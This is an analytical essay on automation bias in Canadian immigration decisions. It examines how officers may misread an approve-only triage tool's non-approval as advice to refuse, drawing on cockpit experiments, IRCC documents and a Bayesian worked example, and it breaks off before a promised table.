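# Automation bias in administrative decisions, and how a missing automatic approval can be read as advice to refuse

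## Automation bias and tools that can only approve

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, or to stop checking because a tool is in use. Psychologists first studied it in simulated cockpits. It is now also a concern in public administration, where officials decide visa and permit applications after software has sorted them and sometimes decided part of the case. Some of this software is approve-only, meaning it can approve an application or part of one but cannot refuse or recommend refusal. Whatever it does not approve goes to an official.

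Suppose a woman applies online for a visa to visit her sister in Canada and plans to bring her young son. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that decides most Canadian visa and permit applications, began testing an approve-only tool on some visitor-visa files in 2018. *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021) gives travelling with a minor as an example of something that prevents automatic approval. (McEvenue was a policy director at IRCC and Mann a lawyer at Justice Canada.) The woman's file therefore goes to an officer, who knows that the tool approves easy cases and did not approve this one. What should the officer conclude?

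The lack of an automatic approval gives the officer almost no information about the merits of her application. Her file left the automatic stream only because of the child, before the model had compared her with anyone. Other files reach the same officer because the model placed them outside the group that officers had almost always approved in the past, and that result may carry some information about the merits. An officer who sees only the non-approval, meaning that an approve-only tool passed the file on, cannot tell the two kinds of file apart.

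Non-approval can therefore be an implicit refusal signal, meaning that an official can read it as advice to refuse even though nobody gave that advice. Whether officials do read it that way is an empirical question, and the relevant research began with studies of aircraft pilots.

### The cockpit experiments

In the 1980s and 1990s the aviation industry automated more and more of the cockpit, largely to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the new aids would also create errors of their own. They set out the idea of automation bias in a 1996 book chapter, and with Mark Burdick of NASA they published the best-known test of it in 1999, under the title *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

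Earlier work had not compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that did. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons whenever a gauge ran into its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended the response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

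Across 100 events the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. These twelve events separate the two kinds of error that the field still uses:

- An omission error is a failure to act because the tool gave no prompt. A gauge goes into the red, the aid announces nothing, and the student does nothing.
- A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output. The aid announces a red gauge, the gauge itself is plainly normal, and the student presses the button anyway.

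Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Aviation Today's trade-press account of the published paper, reports that aided students followed the six wrong instructions 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The figure for omissions is stronger evidence because it has a control group. The 65% has no comparison, since students without the aid had no wrong instructions from it to follow.

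In Skitka's study, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, because the aid was right most of the time. An authority can therefore truthfully report that a tool has improved its decisions on average, even if the tool also produces a new kind of error in a small class of cases. The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. They had been warned that it was fallible, yet most of them still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, both omissions (correlation of 0.44) and commissions (0.66). These correlations, from an analysis of 39 people, don't establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

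Aviation Today describes a related simulation in which trained pilots did no better than the laboratory students, who had no training and nothing at stake. Before the flight the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators would accompany a real engine fire. When the warning display falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them still shut down an engine. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Officials may likewise understand a tool's limits and still follow it, which matters when an authority offers that understanding as a safeguard.

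In the cockpit simulator, the experimenters could count mistakes because a perfect gauge showed the right answer. A visa officer has no such gauge, which makes mistakes in visa decisions harder to measure.

The woman's case also fits the two categories poorly. If the officer refuses her because the tool did not approve her, this resembles an omission error, since the officer fails to approve a good application when there is no prompt to do so. It also resembles a commission error, since the officer acts against her because of a machine output. But that output contained no wrong instruction and was correct that her file had the feature that sends files to an officer, so the mistake lies entirely in what the officer inferred from it.

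### Compliance and reliance

The terms "compliance" and "reliance", from research on alarms, come closer. Compliance is acting when a system signals, and reliance is holding back as long as it does not. A luggage screener who opens a bag because an alarm sounded is complying, and one who lets a bag through because no alarm sounded is relying. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) and *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) both take the distinction from earlier papers by Joachim Meyer.

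In theory the two responses should depend on different facts. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value of the alarm, which is the probability that there is a threat given that the alarm sounded. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that there is no threat given that it did not. Neither is a property of the machine alone. If a share $p$ of bags hold a threat, and the alarm sounds for a share $h$ of the dangerous bags and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

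$$PPV = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}, \qquad NPV = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-h)p}$$

and the same alarm means different things in a queue where threats are common and in one where they are rare.

People do not keep their response to an alarm separate from their response to its silence, although in theory they should. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students steer a cursor while watching a difficult gauge. One group had a perfect alarm for the gauge, and another had an alarm that sounded falsely on 32 of 80 trials but never missed a failure. The second group therefore had no reason to look at the gauge when the alarm was silent. Even then, they steered markedly worse than the first group, apparently because the false alarms had made them check the gauge themselves all the time.

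Wiczorek and colleagues found the same spillover in a task closer to casework. Sixty students judged whether blurred images contained a target digit, after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The researchers measured how readily each student declared a threat under each cue, and compared this with blocks of trials that had no cues. When 95% of the red cues were right, students also relied on the green ones. When only 75% of the red cues were right, they ignored the green ones, although the green cues were equally accurate (90%) in both groups. Overall, the students gave the cues too little weight and would have scored better by always following them. People therefore do not always give cues too much weight, and researchers have to test for this in each setting.

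The same spillover could occur with approve-only tools. Designers set such a tool to approve only near-certain cases, so officials come to trust its approvals. If officials behave like these students, that trust will lead them to give weight to the non-approvals too, regardless of how informative those are. This is an extrapolation from undergraduates looking at blurred digits, and it needs testing on officials.

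Non-approval still doesn't fit neatly under either reliance or compliance. If the tool's approval is the signal, relying on its absence means only that the officer does not treat the file as a plain approval, which is correct. Refusal is a further step that should come only after a full assessment. If the officer instead treats the file's arrival in the manual queue (the files left for full assessment) as the signal, a refusal looks like compliance with an alert that nobody designed and the tool never issued. In the blurred-digit experiment, "no threat" was itself a visible green cue. A queue that holds only non-approved files makes the absence of approval visible in much the same way.

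### Five degrees of machine involvement

How much a tool influences a decision also matters legally. McEvenue and Mann set out five degrees of influence and argue that the greater the influence, the more care an authority must take over fairness and sound reasons.

| Degree | What the machine does | What remains for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sorts files by complexity | The whole decision, with no information from the machine except the complexity level |
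| Triage and synopsis | Sorts files and summarises them, with or without a score | The whole decision, with the summary at hand |
| Triage and recommendation | Sorts files, may add a summary or score, and recommends a result | The whole decision, with the recommendation at hand |
| Automated decision with human review | Produces a decision | Review and the final decision |
| Automated decision without human review | Makes the decision | Nothing before the decision is final |

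The paper does not place IRCC's visa tool on this scale. An approve-only tool's position depends on whether it approves the file. If it does, the part it approves sits at the far end, where the machine decides. In the Canadian case that part is eligibility, meaning whether the applicant meets the programme's requirements. An officer still decides admissibility, meaning whether security, criminal, health or similar grounds bar entry. A file that the tool does not approve sits at the near end, because the machine has only sorted it and the official decides everything.

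An official who takes non-approval as advice to refuse is in effect treating a triage result as a recommendation, even though the software has not changed. McEvenue and Mann reproduce IRCC's internal guidance, which shows that the department knew of the general danger. The guidance warns that the labels green, yellow and red may look like instructions, whereas "straightforward", "average" and "complex" only indicate how much work a file needs. It also treats a system that gives officers no real opportunity to reflect as automated decision-making in fact, even if an officer makes the last click.

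### Why authorities build tools that cannot refuse

The most obvious reason for a tool that can only approve is speed. Applications to IRCC were growing faster than its offices could handle them, and the tool was meant to process easy approvals so that officers had time for harder files. The guidance recommends automating a decision if virtually any officer would reach the same conclusion on the facts, but not if reasonable minds may differ. A tool built on that test leaves officials with the files where judgement matters most and where an unintended hint could most easily change the result.

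Automation is limited to approvals because of who bears the risk of a mistake, not because of speed, which would justify automatic refusals too. When the model finds that an applicant resembles people whom officers approved in the past, the department may accept the risk of approving her automatically. If she resembles people whom officers refused, an automatic refusal would put the risk on her. The guidance therefore requires refusals to rest on evidence about the particular person. It would allow an automatic refusal if her passport appears in Interpol's database of stolen and lost documents, which is a verifiable fact about her own application, but not because her country has a high rate of passport fraud.

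McEvenue and Mann do not treat the matter as settled. Where places are limited, automatically approving one applicant may disadvantage another. The public bears the safety and security risks of a wrong approval, so Canadians may well worry more about letting in a dangerous visitor than about turning away an honest one. The guidance ranks the gravity of a decision, its complexity and the quality of the data above whether the decision is an approval or a refusal. This is one department's account of its own reasons, so it explains the design but is not evidence of how the design works in practice.

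The argument from harm also depends on the unstated premise that an applicant the tool does not approve is no worse off than she would have been without it. This is true of the formal procedure, because officers assess her file in the traditional way and the model plays no further part. It is false if the officer holds the missing approval against her, because she may then be refused partly for resembling other people, even though a human signs the decision.

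This could amount to the legal fault of fettering discretion, which means letting a rule, instruction or tool replace the judgement that the law gives to an official. McEvenue and Mann advise that an officer who receives a flag from a tool should still review the entire file. They also advise that the authority should explain what the tool examines and why it raised the flag, which would take one line in the case of the woman travelling with her son.

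## Canada's visitor-visa triage

The application from the woman travelling with her son would have gone through a system that IRCC designed around much simpler cases. McEvenue and Mann give four reasons why the department chose visitor visas for its 2018 pilot. Many of the applications are routine, and the stakes are generally lower than in applications for permanent residence or citizenship. The number of applications was growing enormously each year. The large online caseloads from China and India gave the department's data scientists plenty of well-structured records.

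The tool that IRCC put into use in 2018 could only approve applications, but an earlier plan appears to have gone further. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, recounts that the researchers Petra Molnar and Lex Gill used access-to-information requests to investigate federal uses of AI. They found that since 2014 IRCC had been developing a system to weigh an application's merits and possible signs of fraud, and to recommend acceptance or refusal.

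### From application to decision

A visitor-visa file in the pilot took this route:

1. The system checked the file for complexity indicators, such as a child travelling with the applicant. A file with one of these went straight to an officer.
2. The system sorted the remaining files into three bins by complexity.
3. If a file fell into a low-complexity category, the system recorded that the applicant was eligible. An officer then checked admissibility only.
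4. If it did not, an officer assessed both eligibility and admissibility in the traditional way, and the model played no further part.

Officers made the final decision on every application.

IRCC's data scientists derived the sorting rules from more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between January 2015 and December 2017. They used supervised machine learning, in which software looks for patterns in examples whose results are already known, to find the factors that had led officers to approve almost unanimously. A senior officer then reviewed the rules and cleared them for use. According to IRCC's web page *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the rules take an if-then form, and the system doesn't create or adopt new ones on its own. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. Its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary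 Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives one example of a simple case: some applicants whom the department has approved to visit Canada in the past ten years.

A standard of near-unanimous approval can exclude applicants from automatic approval even when they are likely to get a visa. If officers had approved 85% of applicants with a certain profile, files matching that profile would still go into the manual queue along with the weakest applications.

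### What the pilot measured

When McEvenue and Mann wrote, the model had triaged over 160,000 files and approved eligibility for more than 55,000, about a third. The other 105,000 or so went to officers for a full assessment. Most files therefore received no automatic approval, which alone is a reason not to count its absence against an applicant.

IRCC told the committee that the system made eligibility assessments 87% faster for non-complex files, and that the department had spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over five years. The speed figure doesn't show whether officers used the time saved to read complex files more carefully, which was the pilot's other purpose.

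In a daily quality check, officers also reviewed a random 10% of the cases the system had processed, and they agreed with the model's decisions 99.5% of the time. The model can only decide that an applicant is eligible, so this figure can only be about approvals. IRCC's committee briefing fits that reading, because it describes the check as a full human review of some of the applications the system selected for approval.

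If the 99.5% rate held for all 55,000 approvals, officers would have disagreed with about 275 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that officers refused 1% of the other 105,000 applicants because the tool had not approved them. That would be more than 1,000 unjustified refusals, nearly four times the number of disagreements. The agreement rate would still be 99.5%, because the sample would include none of those files.

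Even for approvals, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model learned from officers' past decisions and agreement shows that it imitates officers well. McEvenue and Mann describe its outputs as consistent with human decision-making. They don't state whether the reviewing officers know that the model has already approved the file. If the officers do know, automation bias could raise the agreement rate.

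The pilot also got feedback from what visitors did after they arrived. McEvenue and Mann report very few adverse outcomes among the cases the model processed, though they give no number. Where it can, IRCC feeds data about visitors who broke the terms of their stay back into the system, which can reveal that the tool approved someone it should not have. A refused applicant never travels, so nothing that happens later can show that she would have gone home on time. Like the quality check, this feedback therefore cannot detect refusals that were too harsh, only approvals that were too generous.

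If IRCC trains later versions of a model on decisions that officers made after the tool arrived, refusals based on a non-approval would enter the training data as ordinary refusals. The next model would then be less likely to approve similar people. IRCC updated its China and India models in January 2022. Whether the update had this effect depends on which decisions IRCC used for it.

### The expansion since 2018

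Nalbandian counted three visitor-visa triage systems in operation by 2020, for online applications from China, online applications from India, and applications made through visa centres in India. In January 2022 IRCC (2022) announced that it would extend the triage to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada.

Other programmes followed. The launch dates in the table below come from IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. The publication dates come from the government portal where IRCC (2023) posts its Algorithmic Impact Assessments. Federal departments complete these risk questionnaires before they use an automated system.

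| Date | Applications | What the tool can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Visitor visas, online from China and India | Eligibility |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners living in Canada | Eligibility |
| January 2022 | Visitor visas from all other countries | Eligibility |
| October 2022 | Visitor records, which let visitors stay longer | Eligibility |
| December 2022 (assessment published) | Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part |
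| January 2023 (assessment published) | Emergency travel from Ukraine | The whole application, in some cases |
| September 2023 (assessment published) | Work-permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Eligibility |
| Late 2023 | Work permits under International Experience Canada | Eligibility |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners living abroad | Eligibility |
| November 2025 (assessment published) | Study-permit extensions | Eligibility |

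IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* also lists the electronic travel authorisation, an online clearance for travellers who don't need a visa. A system grants it to some applicants without an officer's involvement. The list also shows that officers wrote all the rules for several of the tools, including those for work permits, without machine learning. Officials can therefore misread a non-approval even when no artificial intelligence is involved, because a hand-written checklist that approves some files and passes on the rest creates the same risk.

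By February 2026 IRCC had also given its staff an internal chatbot for writing and summarising. The department does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications, and it repeats that none of its tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. It also denies using "intelligent automation", by which it means AI that learns and makes decisions, but it lists predictive analytics for triage among its uses of AI. These two claims are compatible if people review and finalise the rules before officers rely on them. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024) supports this, stating that the department's systems do not learn or adjust on their own.

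### What officers learn about non-approval

The most direct safeguard against misreading is part of officers' training. In its 2024 note, IRCC says it trains officers to understand that "a lack of an automated approval does not constitute a recommendation to refuse". In the 2026 note, it says more simply that an application should not be refused just because a tool did not automatically approve it.

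The change in wording matters a little. An officer could accept that a non-approval is not a recommendation and still conclude from it that the applicant is probably weak. The newer sentence comes closer to preventing this mistake because it rejects that conclusion as well as the idea that the tool gave advice. But an officer who does not refuse because of the non-approval could still count it as one point against the applicant and let it decide a close case.

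Both versions caution officers against misreading a non-approval without explaining what it means. IRCC's *Policy Playbook on Automated Decision Support*, internal guidance that McEvenue and Mann reproduce in part, sets a higher standard. It says officers need enough training and context to understand precisely what a system's output means. For the woman travelling with her son, one line naming the child as the reason her file went to an officer would be enough, and it would help that officer more than a general warning against reading too much into the result.

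IRCC tells applicants for visitor records on its web page that officers will still approve most of the files that the tool passes on to them. It gives no figure, and these applicants are already in Canada, so the proportion may be quite different for visa applications from abroad. But an officer who knew the approval rate for her own queue could use it instead of mistakenly reading a missing automatic approval as advice to refuse.

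The two notes are evidence that IRCC foresaw the misreading and says it trains officers to avoid it. They don't show whether officers remember the message or whether it changes their decisions on borderline files.

### Labels, bins and a spreadsheet

IRCC completed the first version of the Playbook in June 2019. *Immigration department’s internal ‘playbook’ reveals vision for use of AI* (Balakrishnan, 2022) describes a 56-page version from February 2021 that the news site The Logic obtained through an access-to-information request. One of the Playbook's twelve principles is that "officers should be informed, not led to conclusions". The Playbook illustrates this principle with the department's preference for complexity labels over the colours green, yellow and red.

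The principle is sound, but McEvenue and Mann report no test of how the labels affect officers. "Complex" is a weaker hint than "red", but an officer may still connect complexity with doubts about the applicant. McEvenue and Mann explain that IRCC chose to write guidelines rather than a strict compliance regime, so the Playbook sets out what IRCC wants its designers to do but is not evidence that they did it.

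IRCC describes the manual queue in two different ways. In its assessment of the work-permit tools, complex applications go to officers for regular processing, as before. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020), which covers the China pilot, they go to officers "for a more thorough review". McEvenue and Mann also write about freeing officers for cases that need more scrutiny. If a file gets a harder look because the tool did not approve it, the tool has changed how the department treats the applicant, even if the officer never thinks of the result as advice. Closer review might help the applicant, since an officer with more time may find the merit in an unusual application, but it might also turn up minor doubts that nobody would have looked for in 2017.

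The work-permit assessment has the fullest description of what officers see. It covers two tools, one for post-graduation work permits and one for other work-permit extensions. IRCC released it on the government portal in September 2023, and the immigration website Moving2Canada hosts a copy titled IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

For every application, officers receive a row in an Excel spreadsheet with the triage result and key facts from the file. IRCC describes three protections against undue influence, which it calls automation bias. The spreadsheet presents the triage result and the other information neutrally, officers are trained not to let the triage result influence their decisions, and according to the user manual, the bins are administrative groupings that provide no guidance on an applicant's risk level.

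Even with these protections, officers still see the triage result. IRCC says it includes the key facts to save officers from searching for them in the main case-management system, but that reason doesn't apply to the triage result. Officers need to know whether the tool has already approved eligibility, because this determines what work remains. It is less clear why they need to see which of the other bins a file came from, since IRCC could use the bins to assign work without displaying them.

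Outsiders cannot judge how neutral the presentation is, because IRCC keeps the spreadsheets confidential to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Even if the wording is neutral, officers who work through many files can learn from experience which bins tend to end in refusal.

The manual's claim about risk is also hard to reconcile with the design of the tools. In the same assessment, IRCC explains that the triage criteria include known admissibility concerns, so that those files go immediately to officers with the right expertise. Because admissibility includes criminal and security grounds, a bin that collects such files carries some information about risk, at least on average. The study-permit triage has a similar feature, since IRCC's example of a less complex application is one from a person under 21 who has supplied all the documents and has no adverse information on file.

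IRCC could fairly reply that the manual's wording is an instruction on how to use the bins, and that a bin is never a substitute for reading the file. The wording is right as an instruction but too strong as a description of the bins, and an officer who notices this may take the rest of the manual less seriously. It would be more accurate to tell officers that some files are in a bin because of a known concern and others for harmless reasons, and that they can tell which by reading the file.

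### Withholding the output

IRCC is stricter with the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which it launched in 2023 to manage risk in its growing number of temporary-residence applications. The tool uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that someone tried to misuse a programme, for instance with a forged document. IRCC then uses those patterns to identify new applications that may need further verification.

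In both its 2024 and 2026 notes, IRCC says it does not share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide individual applications, and the tool does not automatically put red flags on files. A two-step process with a person involved is meant to keep officers from refusing someone merely because a system singled out the file. The department evidently keeps the flag from officers because it does not think it enough to tell them that a flag is not proof of fraud.

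This is stronger protection than a training message, because an officer cannot give too much weight to something she has not seen. How well it works depends on what "directly" means. If someone asks for a check on an applicant's bank letter, the deciding officer may see the request and guess that a system prompted it. IRCC's notes don't describe what the officer sees after the second step.

IRCC could hide the triage bins from officers in the same way, but it would be harder to hide that the tool had not approved a file. An officer who must assess eligibility can infer that the tool has not approved it, because otherwise there would be nothing to assess. The daily quality check could make this inference less certain, since it sends some files that the tool selected for approval to a full human review. If those files entered the manual queue unmarked, they would make up about one in twenty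 of the files there, based on the pilot's figures. An officer could then no longer be sure that the tool had not selected her applicant for approval, although she would probably be right to assume so. McEvenue and Mann do not explain whether the files in the check are marked.

Public debate has often confused these systems with Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays basic information from applications in a form officers can read more easily. IRCC says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Balakrishnan reports that IRCC employees created it to cope with rising caseloads. Lawyers protested that it had no legal oversight and made refusals harder to understand and challenge. Gideon Christian, who teaches law and artificial intelligence at the University of Calgary, told the immigration committee of the House of Commons that student-visa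 approval rates for applicants in African countries were getting worse. He added that he could not tell whether the technology was "amazing or discriminatory" because of the secrecy around it.

IRCC is right that a display tool is different from a triage tool, and critics who treat Chinook as a machine that refuses people misdescribe it. But a display can influence a decision through what it shows first and what it leaves out. The work-permit spreadsheet also gathers facts from the file so that officers don't have to search for them, and it includes the triage result with those facts.

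### The impact assessment and its missing premise

The duty to assess such tools comes from Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. Its Directive covers any system that a department uses to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". Before a system goes into use, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers earn points, which place the system on one of four impact levels. In the version that applied in 2024, the levels set these training duties:

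| Impact level | Expected impact | What the department must provide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Nothing |
| II | Moderate | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
| III | High | Documentation, and training courses that staff must complete |
| IV | Very high | Documentation, recurring courses, and a means to verify that staff have completed them |

The work-permit tools are at level II. So are the visitor-visa triage and the first spousal tool, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a parliamentary inquiry. At that level, the Directive required documentation but no training course. IRCC therefore exceeds the minimum by training officers about non-approvals, but that version of the Directive did not require the department to check that officers had taken the training or that the training worked.

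Treasury Board also requires departments to monitor an automated system's outcomes on a regular schedule, to guard against unintentional ones. This requirement would cover excessive refusals in the manual queue only if the system's outcomes include officers' decisions on the files it passes to them, and not just its approvals, which IRCC already checks. The broader reading fits the Directive's purpose better, because the Directive defines an automated decision system to include technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it.

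In its work-permit assessment, IRCC argues that the tools cause no negative impacts because they only approve eligibility and never make or recommend a finding of ineligibility. This conclusion depends on officers treating files the tools don't approve as they would have without the tools. IRCC cannot regard this as certain, since the same document lists measures to stop the triage results from swaying officers.

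The assumption also affected the score. IRCC answered "little to no impact" for individuals' rights, equality and dignity, health, and economic interests, although it had also answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high. Each of the four answers added one point to a total of 52. A more cautious answer might well have left the tools at level II. More seriously, once IRCC had reasoned that the tools could not cause harm, it had no reason to look for harm in the manual queue.

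IRCC considers the questionnaire unnecessary for four stand-alone triage tools, including the one for study permits, because they neither make nor recommend a decision about a client. But a tool that only sorts applications can still produce an implicit signal to refuse if officers see the groups and attach a meaning to them. The exemption also seems to conflict with the Directive's reference to related assessments, unless sorting an application by complexity does not count as assessing it.

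### Peer reviews and records

At level II, a department must also have at least one outside expert review the system, or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The expert may come from another government institution, and IRCC has chosen that option several times. The National Research Council reviewed the visitor-visa triage in 2018. IRCC notes in the portal entry for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that this review does not cover everything in the Directive, which came later. Shared Services Canada, the federal government's technology agency, wrote the review summary that accompanies IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor records.

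IRCC asked data scientists at the foreign ministry to review the International Experience Canada tool. In Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, they set out to validate IRCC's impact assessment, judge whether its quality checks and protective measures were appropriate, and identify the remaining risk. These are the right questions for detecting a problem in the manual queue, provided the reviewers count officers' reactions as part of the system. They also call the routine cases "light-touch", which describes the work rather than the applicant.

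These reviewers are independent of IRCC but not of the government. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), a British human-rights lawyer's comparison of British, Canadian and American immigration tools, recommends that Britain set up an external, independent audit system instead. Outsiders without official access have struggled to study IRCC's systems. Nalbandian used LinkedIn to contact 198 people who listed IRCC or Canada's refugee tribunal as their employer, and 89% did not agree to an interview. A third of the 198 said they were afraid of disclosing confidential information.

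IRCC itself is much better placed. It states in the work-permit assessment that an audit trail records every decision the tools make, and that it logs each override, meaning an officer's decision that departs from the tool's output. But the override log will not reveal misread non-approvals. An officer who refuses an applicant whom the tool did not approve is not departing from an automated decision, so the refusal is not logged as an override, even if it rests entirely on the non-approval.

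A better test would start from the refusal rate in each bin, which IRCC could calculate by matching the triage results in its spreadsheets with officers' final decisions. A high refusal rate in one bin would not prove that officers had misread anything, because the bins hold different kinds of applicants, some with weaker cases. The department would have to compare files with the same features, for example those decided shortly before and after a tool came into use.

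## What a missing approval tells the officer

Officers who judged every file perfectly would still refuse a larger share of the manual queue than of all applications, because the tool has already approved many of the strongest ones. A missing approval is therefore some evidence that an application should be refused. A worked example shows how strong that evidence is and when an officer should stop using it.

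### The queue in numbers

Canada's visitor-visa pilot supplies the starting figures, in round numbers: 160,000 files, of which the tool approved 55,000. Suppose that the officers' 99.5% rate of agreement with the tool was also the share of those 55,000 applicants who were truly eligible. Suppose also that 80% of all 160,000 applicants were eligible. The 80% is purely an assumption, to make the arithmetic possible. The rest follows by subtraction:

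| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 54,725 | 275 | 55,000 |
| Manual queue | 73,275 | 31,725 | 105,000 |
| All files | 128,000 | 32,000 | 160,000 |

In the manual queue 69.8% of applicants are eligible, so the ineligible share is 30.2%, compared with 20% of all applicants.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result in a form that will be useful below. It works with odds. If one applicant in five is ineligible, the odds of ineligibility are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the evidence appears among ineligible applicants with how often it appears among eligible ones. Writing $N$ for a non-approval:

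$$\frac{P(\text{ineligible}\mid N)}{P(\text{eligible}\mid N)} = \frac{P(N\mid \text{ineligible})}{P(N\mid \text{eligible})}\times\frac{P(\text{ineligible})}{P(\text{eligible})}$$

The tool left 31,725 of the 32,000 ineligible applicants (99.1%) and 73,275 of the 128,000 eligible ones (57.2%) unapproved. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.73. A missing approval therefore raises the odds of ineligibility from 0.25 to 0.433, which is a rise in probability from 20% to 30.2%.

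An officer who knows only that the tool did not approve a file should therefore think it somewhat weaker than average, but should still expect the applicant to be eligible. On these numbers, refusing her only because the approval is missing would probably be wrong, and it would also be unfair.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend strongly on the assumption that 80% of applicants are eligible. It would be about 1.5 if 95% were eligible and about 2.3 if only 60% were. The share of the queue that is ineligible depends on the assumption much more. If 60% of all applicants were eligible, 61% of the queue would be ineligible.

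The 30.2% is also an average over different kinds of files. Suppose that 30,000 of the files in the queue are there for a reason unrelated to eligibility, such as a child travelling with the applicant, and that 20% of these applicants are ineligible, the same as for applicants in general. Then 34.3% of the other 75,000 must be ineligible. Before anyone reads her file, the woman travelling with her son has a 20% chance of being ineligible, the same as without the tool. An officer who doesn't know why her file is in the queue will start from 30.2%, which is too high for her and slightly too low for the others.

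### Counting the same fact twice

All of this applies before the officer opens the file. Suppose the tool uses only facts that the officer also reads, and it did not automatically approve one applicant because she has never had a Canadian visa. The officer notices this too, weighs it with the rest of the file, and concludes that she is 60% likely to be eligible. If we simplify the real decision by assuming that the officer approves anyone who is more likely than not to be eligible, she gets her visa.

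But then the officer remembers that the tool did not approve her and counts that against her as well. Odds of 60 to 40 in her favour are 1.5. Dividing by 1.73 leaves 0.87, a probability of about 46%, so the officer refuses her. The missing visa history has counted against her twice, once as a fact in the file and once through the non-approval it caused.

Bayes' rule doesn't allow the second deduction. The tool's rules are fixed, so files with the same facts always get the same result. If $F$ stands for all the facts in this file, the tool leaves every file with those facts unapproved, whether or not the applicant is eligible:

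$$\frac{P(N\mid F,\text{ineligible})}{P(N\mid F,\text{eligible})}=\frac{1}{1}=1$$

Multiplying the odds by 1 changes nothing, so the officer's estimate should stay at 60%. The ratio of 1.73 is correct for someone who has read none of the file, and it falls towards 1 as the officer reads the facts the tool used.

The error changes decisions only in close cases. An officer who made it in full would wrongly refuse visas to applicants she had rated between 50% and about 63% likely to be eligible. A department that reviewed only clear cases would therefore miss it.

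Experts do make this kind of mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease. Some judged the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare how far they changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. The results best fitted a model in which radiologists treated the AI's estimate and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Measured against the joint opinion of five specialists, the AI alone did better than 78% of the radiologists, but giving radiologists its estimates didn't improve their performance on average.

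Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. This could reduce the effect of the double count. If the visa officer gave the non-approval half its proper weight (by dividing her odds by the square root of 1.73), her estimate would fall from 60% to 53% and she would still approve the application. She would wrongly refuse only the applicants she had first rated between 50% and 57%. We don't know how large the effect is in visa offices, and a radiologist who sees a numerical estimate may react differently from an officer who sees only that an approval is missing.

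### When a non-approval adds something

An officer who has read the file can still learn something from a non-approval if the tool used data she cannot see, such as a match in a closed database. McEvenue and Mann report that IRCC used no external data to create its China model, so that model is less likely to have relied on facts hidden from the officer. This doesn't establish what data later tools use.

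A missing approval also adds information if the officer only skims the file, because it stands in for the facts she has not read. If she has too many files and too little time, considering it could make her guesses more accurate on average. This makes the shortcut hard to train away, because it works for exactly those officers who fail to review the whole file as they should. The applicant bears the risk, since a fact the officer never read may have an innocent explanation later in the file.

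A harder objection is that an officer may read every fact and still weigh them badly. IRCC's model drew on far more earlier decisions than any one officer has seen, so its result might correct a beginner who is too generous to a certain kind of applicant. But a non-approval is a very crude correction, because it doesn't distinguish a profile that officers had usually approved from one they had usually refused. The officer would learn more from seeing the profile's past approval rate, but showing it to her would come much closer to a recommendation.

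### Why high approval rates make the problem worse

The information in a non-approval grows with the share of applications that the tool approves. If its approvals were always correct, and it approved a share $s$ of all eligible applicants, the likelihood ratio would be

$$\frac{P(N\mid \text{ineligible})}{P(N\mid \text{eligible})}=\frac{1}{1-s}$$

So a tool that approves half of the eligible applicants gives a ratio of 2, and one that approves nine in ten gives a ratio of 10. The table uses the assumptions of the Canadian example (80% of all applicants eligible, 99.5% of approvals correct) and varies only how many applicants the tool approves. The last column shows what happens to an applicant the officer rates at 60% if the officer then counts the non-approval in full.

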